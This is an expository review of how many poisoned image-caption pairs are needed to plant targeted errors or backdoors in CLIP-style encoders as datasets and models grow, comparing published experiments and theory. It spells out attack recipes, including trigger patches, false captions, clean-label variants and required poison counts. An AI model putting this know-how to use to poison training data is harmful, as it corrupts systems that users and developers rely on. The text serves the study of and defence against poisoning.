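# Whether larger datasets and models dilute or amplify poisoning of contrastive image-text encoders

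## What is a contrastive encoder, and how could scale dilute poisoned data?

A contrastive encoder is a machine-learning model that turns its inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) so that matching inputs get similar vectors and non-matching inputs get dissimilar ones. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. It matches images with text. Image search tools, image generators and language models that accept images have all used such encoders.

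Developers train contrastive encoders on image-text pairs from the public web, which are too numerous to check by hand. In a data poisoning attack, someone publishes images with false captions, a web crawler collects them, and the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. Training sets have grown from a few million pairs to a few billion. This growth might protect the model, because a fixed number of false pairs becomes a smaller fraction of the data. But poisoning might become easier if larger models learn rare patterns from fewer examples. Published experiments disagree on how many false pairs an attack needs, and the results are harder to compare because "scale" and "how many" can each mean several things.

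### How CLIP learns from pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length (512 or 1,024 numbers in common versions). Both vectors lie in one shared space, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

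CLIP's developers first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this hard to scale. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. A batch of B image-caption pairs has B² possible pairings, of which B are correct and B² − B are wrong. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

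The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, goes by the name InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For the images in a batch it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_j,t_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(s(x_j,t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here x_j is the vector of image j, t_j the vector of its own caption, s the cosine similarity and τ a number called the temperature. Each image is scored against every caption in the batch, and the scores are converted into probabilities that add up to one. The fraction is the probability given to the image's own caption. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks, and the loss is the average over the batch. CLIP's full loss averages this with a second term, computed the same way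 but scoring each caption against every image. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives both terms.

The temperature sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it. At 0.07, a caption that scores 0.2 higher than another in cosine similarity gets about 17 times its probability, so fairly small movements of a vector can decide which caption gets the highest probability.

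InfoNCE is still widely used, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) notes. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) offers an alternative that classifies each image-text combination as a match or non-match without comparing it with others in the batch. Both methods treat an image and its caption as a match during training, even when the two don't belong together.

CLIP can sort images into classes chosen after training. The user writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The image gets the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled example images. The words around the label can clarify an ambiguous one such as "crane", which names both a bird and a machine among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard test collection.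 Because the label depends only on where the image's vector lies relative to the text vectors, an attacker who can move the image's vector can change the label.

### What the attacker plants

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the two attacks considered here. Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to try either attack on encoders that combine images and text.

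In targeted poisoning, an attacker who wants CLIP to label one particular photo of a dog as a basketball pairs that photo with a caption such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". Other photos of dogs should keep their correct label. For a backdoor, the attacker might paste a small checkerboard into the corner of an unrelated street scene and caption it "a photo of a banana", then paste the same checkerboard into a different picture with another caption about bananas. The patch in Carlini and Terzis's standard setup measures 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of the area. If the backdoor works, CLIP labels any image with the patch as a banana.

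In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas, and relies on training to connect the patch with the word. This requires no false captions.

An ordinary image classifier has fixed labels, so training on a mislabelled image can only change how the model handles the image. CLIP can also change how it represents the caption, so training on the false dog-basketball pair can move the photo's vector towards the caption's, the caption's towards the photo's, or both. The attacker needs the photo's vector to move. If only the caption's vector moves, the photo's vector stays among those of other dogs, and a zero-shot classifier that uses a different sentence about basketballs will still classify the photo correctly.

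Carlini and Terzis address this by pairing the same photo with many different captions about basketballs. Training could in principle shift the embeddings of all those captions, but shifting the embedding of the one image is simpler, and the unpoisoned basketball pictures elsewhere in the data keep the caption embeddings roughly in place. The attacker can find captions by searching the training data for the word "basketball". Most of the results fit, though some don't, such as one that describes a hoop on the side of a rural home. Alternatively, the attacker can reuse the 80 prompt sentences that CLIP's developers use to build their zero-shot classifier. Backdoor pairs vary the captions for the same reason, and they also vary the pictures so that the patch is the only thing the images have in common.

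### The question in symbols

Let N be the number of training examples. The poison count, P, is the number of distinct poisoned examples among them, so one photo with 300 different captions counts as 300. The poison share, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is P/N.

The required count, P*, is the smallest number of poisoned examples that reaches a stated success rate in a given setup. The success rate is the fraction of trials in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. P* is meaningful only when the rate and setup are specified, because a count that works in half of trials may be far too small to work in 90% of them, and a targeted attack on one photo can have a very different P* from a backdoor that must work on every photo.

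How does P* change as N grows? A convenient way to write the answer is

$$P^{*} \propto N^{\gamma}$$

where γ is the scaling exponent. Take Carlini and Terzis's example of 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, a share of 0.01%, and assume for illustration that 300 is exactly the required count. The table shows what an attacker would then need in a dataset ten times as large.

| Scaling exponent γ | Pairs needed at 30 million | Share at 30 million | Effect of more data |
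|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (below 0) | about 95 | 0.0003% | Amplifies the poison: fewer pairs do the same damage |
| 0 | 300 | 0.001% | None: the count is constant |
| 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | about 950 | 0.003% | Partial dilution: the count rises, the share falls |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.01% | Full dilution: the share is constant |
| 1.5 (above 1) | about 9,500 | 0.03% | More than full dilution: even the share must rise |

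The word "dilution" suggests an exponent of 1, which is plausible in some settings. NIST describes attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs, such as all records that share certain features, in which the number of poisoned samples is proportional to the size of the subpopulation. By the same reasoning, a web crawl ten times as large contains roughly ten times as many honestly captioned pictures of dogs, and an attacker who wanted the encoder to match all dogs with basketballs would have to outweigh them. An exponent of 0 is plausible where the honest data have no bearing on the false association. However many pairs a crawler adds, hardly any will contain the attacker's checkerboard, so hardly any can contradict the association that the poisoned pairs create. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), a theory paper, puts the amount of poison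 a backdoor requires between constant (γ = 0) and linear (γ = 1) in the size of the training set.

The exponent γ may vary with dataset size. The required count P* could stay flat up to some N and then rise, or it could grow with the logarithm of N, in which case γ would be small and positive and would shrink as N grew. The exponent between any two dataset sizes is still the logarithm of the ratio of the required counts divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the dataset sizes. If ten times as much data doubles P*, γ over that range is about 0.3.

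### Three things that grow

So far "scale" has meant N, the number of distinct pairs. Developers also add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the networks) and train for more steps, and either change could alter P* even if the dataset stays the same. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) varied all three separately, using only unpoisoned training. It tested five sizes of image encoder, datasets of 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion pairs, and training runs of 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats.

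The number of repeats matters a good deal for poisoning. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and an exposure is one presentation of one poisoned example, so 300 poisoned pairs over 30 epochs give 9,000 exposures. If the dataset becomes ten times larger and the developer still trains for 30 epochs, training takes ten times as many steps and the model still gets 9,000 exposures, spread more thinly. If the developer keeps the number of steps fixed instead, training lasts only 3 epochs and the exposures drop to 900. An attacker who needed 9,000 exposures would need no more pairs than before in the first case, but ten times as many in the second. The exponent could therefore be 0 or 1 depending on a choice about training length that has nothing to do with the attack. The number of repeats varies widely in practice. At 13 billion samples seen, each pair appears about 160 times in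 a dataset of 80 million and fewer than 6 times in Cherti and colleagues' largest dataset.

The effect of dataset size is also hard to separate from that of model size, because developers usually increase both together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with language models, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter. They point out that the extra clean data could dilute the poison, while the larger model could need less poison because it learns from fewer examples. If the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as both grow, these two effects might therefore be cancelling out. To check, they also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which changes N but not the number of parameters.

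### Fixed share and fixed count

Many experiments that appear to measure γ can't, because of what they hold constant. In a fixed-share design, the experimenter chooses P/N and keeps it the same as N changes. Huang and colleagues used the same shares (0.01%, 0.07% and 0.1%) for datasets of 3 million and 12 million pairs, which was reasonable because they were testing detectors. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) likewise poisoned 0.1% of the training data for language models of every size in its main experiments.

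Suppose an attack that poisons 0.01% of the pairs succeeds with 3 million pairs and again with 30 million. The larger run contained 3,000 poisoned pairs, so 3,000 are enough at that size. This doesn't show whether 300 or even 95 would also have been enough, because nobody trained models with those counts. The result is equally consistent with the required share staying constant, the required count staying constant, and the required count falling. It is even consistent with an exponent somewhat above 1, if the smaller run needed fewer than its 300 poisoned pairs. A success at 3 million and a failure at 30 million with the same share would be more informative, because it would show that P* grew faster than N.

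A fixed-count design holds P constant, for example at 300, while N varies. If the attack still works at 30 million pairs, 300 poisoned pairs are enough at that size, and the attacker doesn't need to poison a constant 0.01% of the data. This is the right kind of evidence for a constant count, but if P is well above the minimum needed, the experiment can miss growth in that minimum. If 50 poisoned pairs suffice at 3 million and 250 at 30 million, an experiment with 300 succeeds at both sizes and its results look flat, even though the required count grows as N^0.7. Carlini and Terzis ran their fixed-count experiment with 300 pairs and with 75, and less growth could go undetected at the lower count.

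The most reliable design varies the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples and finds the threshold at each dataset size. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language-model agents, combined poison counts from 25 to 3,181 with clean counts from 795 to 3,181 and repeated the combinations near the threshold with four random seeds, for a total of 161 short training runs on small datasets. Carlini and Terzis estimate that training one CLIP model takes roughly 100 GPU-hours on 3 million image-text pairs and 600 on 15 million. At those rates, 161 runs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and nearly 100,000 at the larger. Even the larger size is far below that of the datasets used to train the CLIP models that people use.

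## Do larger image-text datasets need more poisoned pairs?

Carlini and Terzis tested backdoors in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor worked about equally well at every size, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. This experiment is still the most direct evidence on the question. It suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, but the results would look nearly the same if the number needed grew in proportion to the dataset. Their results for targeted poisoning suggest that larger datasets dilute the poison.

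### A fixed count in datasets of different sizes

Carlini and Terzis worked mainly with Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of 3 million captioned images from the web. They trained a standard CLIP model with a ResNet-50, a common image network, as its image encoder, and reported the model's size as 29 million parameters. Training on more than 3 million pairs would have cost too much for this experiment, so they cut CC3M down to as few as 50,000 pairs. They planted either 300 or 75 poisoned pairs, always with the checkerboard in the upper left corner, and trained eight models for each setting.

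Eight models are too few to measure an attack success rate well. Carlini and Terzis had earlier trained 32 models for each of three poison shares, which took almost 10,000 GPU-hours. For the dataset-size experiment they used a less noisy measure of their own, the backdoor z-score:

$$z=\Big(\operatorname*{Mean}_{u,v}\big[\langle f(u\oplus bd),f(v\oplus bd)\rangle\big]-\operatorname*{Mean}_{u,v}\big[\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle\big]\Big)\cdot\Big(\operatorname*{Var}_{u,v}\big[\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle\big]\Big)^{-1}$$

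Here u and v are two ordinary images, f is the image encoder, ⊕ bd means "with the trigger pasted on", and the angle brackets give the similarity of two vectors. The score is the average similarity of two images that both carry the trigger, minus the average similarity of two images without it, scaled by how much the latter normally varies.

The printed formula divides by the variance, but it was probably meant to divide by the standard deviation. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two ordinary images. Carlini and Terzis call this gap of 0.68 five standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.14 and the variance about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but all the scores they quote are below 6.

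With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs and the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed high up to 1 million pairs and dropped at 2 and 3 million, the only statistically significant change. In a separate series on the full 3 million pairs, 75 poisoned pairs gave a z-score of 2.5, about half the score with 300. Carlini and Terzis infer that once the number of poisoned samples passes a threshold, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

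They trained for 30 epochs in every experiment, so smaller datasets got fewer training steps. At their batch size of 1,024, 30 epochs take about 1,500 steps on 50,000 pairs and about 88,000 on 3 million. The 300 poisoned pairs therefore got 9,000 exposures at every dataset size, and the 75 got 2,250. The flat result doesn't cover developers who use the same number of steps at every dataset size.

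The z-score also measures only whether images with the trigger resemble one another, not whether CLIP labels them as bananas. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity, but that label might not be "banana". This is a particular concern for the smallest datasets, since an encoder trained for 1,500 steps may not have learned to recognize bananas well but could still learn to group images by a checkerboard.

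### Which exponents fit the z-scores?

If an attack counts as successful only when it reaches the full z-score, 75 poisoned pairs were enough in a dataset of one million pairs but too few in one of two million, and 300 were enough at three million. The required count P* must therefore have risen between one and two million. The table shows P* at other dataset sizes for four values of the scaling exponent γ, assuming for illustration that P* was exactly 75 at one million.

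| γ | P* at 50,000 | P* at 1 million | P* at 2 million | P* at 3 million | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | No: 75 pairs should still work at 3 million |
| 0.3 | about 31 | 75 | about 92 | about 104 | Yes |
| 1 | about 4 | 75 | 150 | 225 | Yes |
| 1.5 | about 1 | 75 | about 212 | about 390 | No: 300 pairs should fail at 3 million |

Full dilution (γ = 1) fits the results of Carlini and Terzis. If the attack always needed 0.0075% of the data, 300 poisoned pairs would succeed at every dataset size tested and 75 would begin to fail just above a million pairs, as they observed. Four poisoned pairs would then be enough in a dataset of 50,000, which seems unlikely for a backdoor, but they didn't test any count below 75 in the small datasets.

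In the table, an exponent of 1.5 fails to fit only because of the assumed required count at a million pairs. If that count were 30, the same exponent would give 85 at two million and 156 at three million, which also fits the results. If that count can take any value, the results fit exponents from just above 0 to about 3.4. If a z-score of 2.5 counts as success, 75 poisoned pairs were enough at every dataset size, so the required count could have stayed constant or even fallen as the dataset grew.

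In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test using the attack success rate itself. They planted 1,500 backdoored pairs in sets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs from CC3M, and the attack succeeded on 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94% of test images. These results fit a constant count, but the test could easily have missed growth in the required count, because the same group got 95% success with only 75 backdoored pairs in the full 3 million.

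Dataset size did make a difference when Bansal and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor. Their defence, also called CleanCLIP, trains the poisoned model further on 100,000 clean pairs. Afterwards, the attack still worked on 24.66% of images for the model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million. They attribute this to the smaller share of poisoned pairs in the larger datasets. But the larger datasets also gave the model more training steps on clean data, so a better encoder could also explain the result.

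### Five times the data and five times the poison

Carlini and Terzis also ran targeted attacks on a larger dataset, a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC (a collection of Flickr photos). For each attack, they picked a random photo and a random target class from ImageNet's 1,000, then planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Several attacks with different photos could share one model without interfering with each other, so 32 models were enough to measure success at many poison counts.

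Three poisoned pairs in CC3M's 3 million made the model misclassify the chosen photo 40% of the time. Fifteen poisoned pairs in YFCC's 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Both cases used one poisoned pair per million and the same number of epochs.

The 15 pairs succeeded half as often as the 3, although the two rates should be equal if only the share of poisoned pairs mattered, and 15 should do better if only the count mattered. Taken at face value, these results mean that an attacker who wants 40% success needs about 3 pairs in the smaller dataset and more than 15 in the larger one. That is more than five times as many poisoned pairs for five times the data, which puts γ above 1. Carlini and Terzis still write that poisoning the YFCC model "isn't much harder", and give the 15-pair result as their example. This is reasonable in practical terms, because 15 pairs are still very few for an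 attacker to plant, but the example doesn't support it as a claim about scaling.

Sampling error could account for part of the gap. With 32 models, 40% is about 13 successes and 20% is about 6, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 26% to 58% and from 9% to 35%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in fourteen. Equal rates would still leave γ at 1, however. If the number of poisoned pairs needed stayed constant as datasets grew, 15 pairs should succeed more often than 3, and chance alone is a poor explanation for why these results don't show that.

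The better argument that the number of poisoned pairs needed stays constant is that CC3M and YFCC differ in more than size. Their captions come from different sources and differ in how carefully they describe the images. If YFCC would be harder to poison even at 3 million pairs, then some or all of the drop from 40% to 20% is not due to scale. Poisoning a 3-million-pair sample of YFCC would settle this, but Carlini and Terzis don't report doing so.

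### Does noise in the captions matter?

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the two collections at equal size by training a ResNet-50 CLIP for 10 epochs on a million pairs from each. Their backdoor triggers are text, either a rare word ("zx") or a stock sentence ("Please return high-quality results."), and any search query containing the trigger should return pictures of boats. They measured how often a boat appeared among the first five or ten results.

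On the CC3M sample, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs pushed both measures above 80%. On the YFCC sample, the word trigger needed 75 pairs and the sentence trigger 250. Yao and colleagues think that YFCC's noisier captions make it harder for the model to learn any association, including a false one. The encoder trained on YFCC was also worse without any poison, classifying 11% of clean test images correctly against 33% for the one trained on CC3M, although the test images came from CC3M, which favoured the CC3M encoder.

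The choice of dataset can therefore change the number of poisoned pairs required by a factor of up to about five at the same dataset size. Full dilution (an exponent of 1) also predicts a factor of five between 3 and 15 million pairs. Anyone who compared the sentence trigger on 3 million pairs of CC3M and 15 million pairs of YFCC could mistake the effect of noise for full dilution.

It is less clear that noise explains Carlini and Terzis's result, which concerned targeted poisoning. When Yao and colleagues attacked single photos, success levelled off at 35 poisoned captions per photo on both datasets. Their method succeeded about 96% of the time on CC3M and 92% on YFCC, a difference of one photo in 24. Noise may matter more with 3 or 15 poisoned pairs than with 35, which is well above what the attack needs, but Yao and colleagues give no separate figures for counts that low.

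### Why do papers disagree about the count at 3 million?

The number of poisoned pairs a backdoor needs varies widely between research groups, even when they train on the same 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis report about 50% success with 300 poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues report 95.26% with 75, 98.1% with 300 and 99.94% with 1,500. Huang and colleagues likewise describe success as almost perfect when 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, which is 300 pairs in CC3M. The first two groups used the same type of image encoder, but their setups differed in most other respects.

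| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 300 pairs | about 50% | 98.1% |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 |
| Exposures of the 300 pairs | 9,000 | 19,200 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Training steps | about 88,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the model) | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Trigger | checkerboard, always in the upper left | random-noise patch, anywhere in the image |
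| Poisoned captions | real captions that mention the target class | stock sentences such as "a photo of a banana" |
| Models per poison count | 32 | 1 |

The longer training doesn't fully explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' 75 pairs got 4,800 exposures in total and reached 95%, while Carlini and Terzis's 300 pairs got 9,000 and reached only 50%. The position of the trigger doesn't explain it either. When Carlini and Terzis placed the patch at random locations in 75 poisoned images, the z-score was close to zero, and random placement was better only above about 300 pairs. Bansal and colleagues also placed their patches at random, but succeeded with 75 pairs.

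The captions are a more promising explanation. Training on poisoned pairs captioned "a photo of a banana" pulls images with the trigger towards the text vector that a zero-shot classifier will later use to label them. Carlini and Terzis deliberately avoided this advantage in their backdoor experiments by using only captions already in the data, which mention the target class in many contexts. Their results fit this explanation. The z-scores show that 300 poisoned pairs made the embeddings of images with the trigger very similar to one another, yet only about half of the attacks on the zero-shot classifier succeeded. The embeddings may have formed a tight group that was often not close enough to the target class's text vector.

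AdamW and the much larger number of steps could also have helped the model learn a rare pattern, and nobody has changed these factors one at a time. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups sampled their attacks. Bansal and colleagues always chose "banana" as the target and trained one model per count, so their figures provide little information about how success varies between targets or training runs.

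A third set of results falls in between. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, planted 150 backdoored pairs in a million pairs from CC3M, and the attack succeeded 78% of the time on a model without defences. In smaller experiments, they planted 90 in 100,000, and the success rate was 37.5% in one test and 42.3% in another. The smaller dataset had six times the poison share but about half the success rate. This is hard to explain if the poison share determines success, though training on the smaller set was also much shorter, at about 12,000 steps against 47,000. The same paper states that a million-pair dataset is easier to attack than one of 3 million, but it doesn't test this, and its results at two dataset sizes suggest the opposite.

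At 3 million pairs, a 50% success rate required about 300 poisoned pairs under one training recipe and fewer than 75 under another. This difference is at least as large as any effect of dataset size that Carlini and Terzis could have detected between 1 and 3 million pairs. We can estimate γ by comparing counts from different papers only if the papers used the same recipe.

### What tests at a fixed share can show

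Several groups varied the dataset size while keeping the share of poisoned samples constant. Yao and colleagues did this for their text attacks on CC3M and YFCC. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, which they take as support for Carlini and Terzis's view that the number of poisoned samples is what matters.

The rise in success is evidence against the simplest version of full dilution, in which a given share of poisoned pairs works equally well at every dataset size. But the test can't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs, because the clean pairs and training steps increased with it. Success could have improved because the model was trained on more poisoned pairs, or because it was a better encoder and learned the association more reliably. The plateau is even less informative, since it would appear whether the attack needs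 a constant number of poisoned pairs or a constant share.

Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, ran a fixed-share test that gives some support to dilution. They fine-tuned CLIP (continued training the finished model) on COCO, a collection of photos with about five captions each, and on random samples of a half and a quarter of it. They poisoned 0.24% of the pairs each time, or 1,420 pairs in the full dataset and about 355 in the quarter. Their attack, which was broader than targeted poisoning, paired captions about boats with pictures of dogs so that searches for boats would return dogs.

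The attack's strength showed no correlation with dataset size. The attack still had room to improve. With the full dataset, the highest-ranked dog picture came up at rank 15 on average, compared with 123 before poisoning, and other runs showed that a higher share of poisoned pairs improved the result. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't seem to be because even 355 poisoned pairs were more than enough. More poison helped at a fixed dataset size but not when clean data grew in proportion, which suggests that γ is close to 1 for this attack. The evidence is thin, with three dataset sizes and one pair of classes, and it comes from fine-tuning.

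An exponent near 1 is plausible for an attack on a whole class, because honest captions about boats directly contradict the poisoned ones. Yang, He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried every combination of 20 classes on another dataset. The hardest attacks tried to link captions to pictures of people. Many photos labelled "chair" or "TV monitor" also show people, so the data contained far more honest pictures of people than the labels suggested.

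Some experiments on image-only encoders, which learn without captions by matching two altered copies of the same picture, also kept the poisoned share constant. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes a targeted attack that poisons 1% of the training images by placing the chosen picture next to one from the target class. When the later task was to detect face masks, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, and in all 10 with 1,000 among 100,000. On the full ImageNet dataset, with about 13,000 poisoned images among 1.3 million, it succeeded in 7 of 10. These rates are compatible with no change, because each comes from only ten trials and the three image collections differ.

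*CorruptEncoder* (2022) presents a backdoor attack on image-only encoders that by default uses 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the training set. The attack worked on ImageNet subsets of several sizes, and the paper calls it "agnostic" to the size of the dataset. But the paper doesn't specify whether the count stayed at 650 or the share stayed at 0.5% across those subsets, so the result can't be used to estimate γ.

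### More clean data can help the attacker or hinder it

A larger dataset contains more clean examples of the attacker's target class, and their effect on a backdoor isn't obvious. *CorruptEncoder* tested a version of its attack for CLIP on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, and found that Carlini and Terzis's method did poorly when the data contained few clean pairs of the target class. The suggested reason is that their poisoned pairs connect the trigger with a word, such as "dog", and rely on the clean pairs to connect that word with pictures of dogs. With too few clean pairs, the trigger is tied to a word that the model has barely linked to images of dogs.

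To fix this, the CLIP version of *CorruptEncoder* adds a second kind of poisoned pair, which matches real pictures of the target class with its name. An attacker who uses the simpler method benefits from a larger dataset up to a point, because other people's photos already supply such pairs. For rare target classes, the required number of poisoned pairs could even fall as the dataset grows, which would make γ negative over that range.

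*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports the opposite for image-only encoders. With "truck" as the target class and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, neither *PoisonedEncoder* nor *CorruptEncoder* installed a backdoor. According to the paper, both attacks assume the target class is absent from the training data, and the thousands of clean truck images interfered with the link between the trigger and the class.

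This explanation is incomplete, because *CorruptEncoder* reached 96.2% success in a test where the target, a breed of dog, did appear in the training data. The proportions may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so clean truck images outnumbered the 500 poisoned images ten to one. In the dog test, about 1,300 clean images of the target breed outnumbered the 650 poisoned images only two to one. If success depends on the ratio of poisoned images to clean images of the target class, these attacks would need more poisoned images as the dataset grew. But the two tests also used different images and different implementations, so this remains a guess.

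Image-only encoders have no text to connect the trigger with the class, so the attack has to tie the trigger directly to images of the class. This may be why clean images weaken the attack on these encoders but strengthen it on CLIP.

### The range of sizes and exponents

The fixed-count backdoor tests on CLIP cover a 60-fold range of dataset sizes, from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. Tests of targeted poisoning use up to 15 million pairs, but reach that size only by switching to a different collection of images. Bansal and colleagues also backdoored OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million pairs, with 94.6% success. However, they fine-tuned the finished model on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, so this doesn't show what 1,500 poisoned pairs would do if scattered among the original 400 million.

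For backdoors, the results are consistent with a constant number of poisoned pairs if a weakened effect still counts as success, and with an exponent of 1 or more if it doesn't. A small positive exponent, around 0.3, would also fit, without implying that four pairs could backdoor a dataset of 50,000. For targeted poisoning, the two published figures imply an exponent of at least about 1, unless YFCC's noisier captions explain the difference. None of these experiments located the threshold at each dataset size. *SilentCall* did so for fine-tuned language models and found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. Testing CLIP with 10 to 300 poisoned pairs in datasets of 100,000, 1 million and 3 million would distinguish an exponent of 0.3 from one of 1, because the two predict very different thresholds in the smallest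 dataset.

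## Are larger encoders easier to poison?

If larger encoders need less poison, using them could offset any dilution from larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis found that larger encoders were easier to backdoor, but their largest had only 30 million parameters. The pattern could also mean that very small encoders learn too little to learn a backdoor. In tests on bigger encoders, size has not consistently helped the attacker, though many of the attacks had success rates too close to 100% to show a difference.

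### From 1 million to 30 million parameters

Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to train anything larger than their standard encoder, so they tested smaller ones. They again compared z-scores across eight models per setting. The backdoor never worked in an encoder with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, some runs scored 5.4 and others 0.3. With 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

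When poisoning did implant the backdoor in a 5-million-parameter encoder, the backdoor was about as strong as in an encoder six times the size. Encoder size therefore seems to have affected how often poisoning succeeded more than how strong the backdoor was.

The z-score couldn't have risen much further, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which limits the standard encoder's score to about 6.5. Even if a 300-million-parameter encoder were far easier to backdoor, its z-score with a lot of poisoned data would look almost the same.

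The low scores are hard to interpret too, because the z-score also depends on how well the encoder separates ordinary images. Carlini and Terzis note that their larger encoders were more accurate. A 1-million-parameter encoder that gives most images similar vectors would score low partly because it is a poor encoder.

### Growing vulnerability or a minimum size?

One explanation is that larger encoders learn rare patterns from fewer examples, as larger language models often do. The required count P* would then keep falling at 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Alternatively, an encoder may need some minimum size to learn any rare pattern, clean or poisoned. P* would then level off above that size, and the 1-million-parameter encoder would be safe only because it is too small to learn rare patterns.

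Both explanations fit the published z-scores, but three experiments could tell them apart:

- Train larger encoders with a poison count that only partly works. On 3 million pairs, 75 poisoned pairs gave Carlini and Terzis's standard encoder a z-score of 2.5. If a 300-million-parameter encoder scored 5 with the same 75 pairs, vulnerability would still be growing. If it also scored 2.5, the effect would have levelled off.
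- Add a harmless rare pattern, such as 300 photos that show an unusual logo, with captions that name it. If the 1-million-parameter encoder fails to learn the logo as well as the checkerboard, it is simply too small for rare patterns.
- Give the smallest encoder much more poison. If 3,000 poisoned pairs succeed where 300 failed, it has room for the backdoor but needs more examples to learn it.

Carlini and Terzis report none of these. They also give z-scores for each encoder size rather than required counts, so readers cannot calculate from their results how fast P* falls as the encoder grows.

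### What does the theory of excess capacity predict?

Larger models might be easier to backdoor because they have capacity left over after learning their real task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into theorems. They studied a simpler problem than CLIP's, in which a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and made several assumptions:

- Some classifier in the family that the developer is choosing from labels all real inputs correctly.
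- Each class makes up at least 2% of the data.
- Training finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's correct label.
- The attacker knows the correct classifier and the distribution of the data.

The central quantity is the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the family can label in any combination without changing its answers on real data. Suppose a linear classifier takes ten features as input, but two of them are zero in every real image. An attacker can design a trigger that switches on one of those two, and the classifier can then attach any label to that feature and still classify all real images correctly. In general, if real data occupy s of a linear classifier's d dimensions, its memorization capacity for such triggers is at least d − s.

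Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the memorization capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. They count an attack as successful only if some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant backdoors with up to k different triggers at once, but the theorem doesn't show that a higher capacity makes any single backdoor easier to plant.

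The number of poisoned examples m that guarantees success is of the order of

$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H) is the VC dimension of the model family H, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of poisoned examples needed for the guarantee stays constant as the dataset grows.

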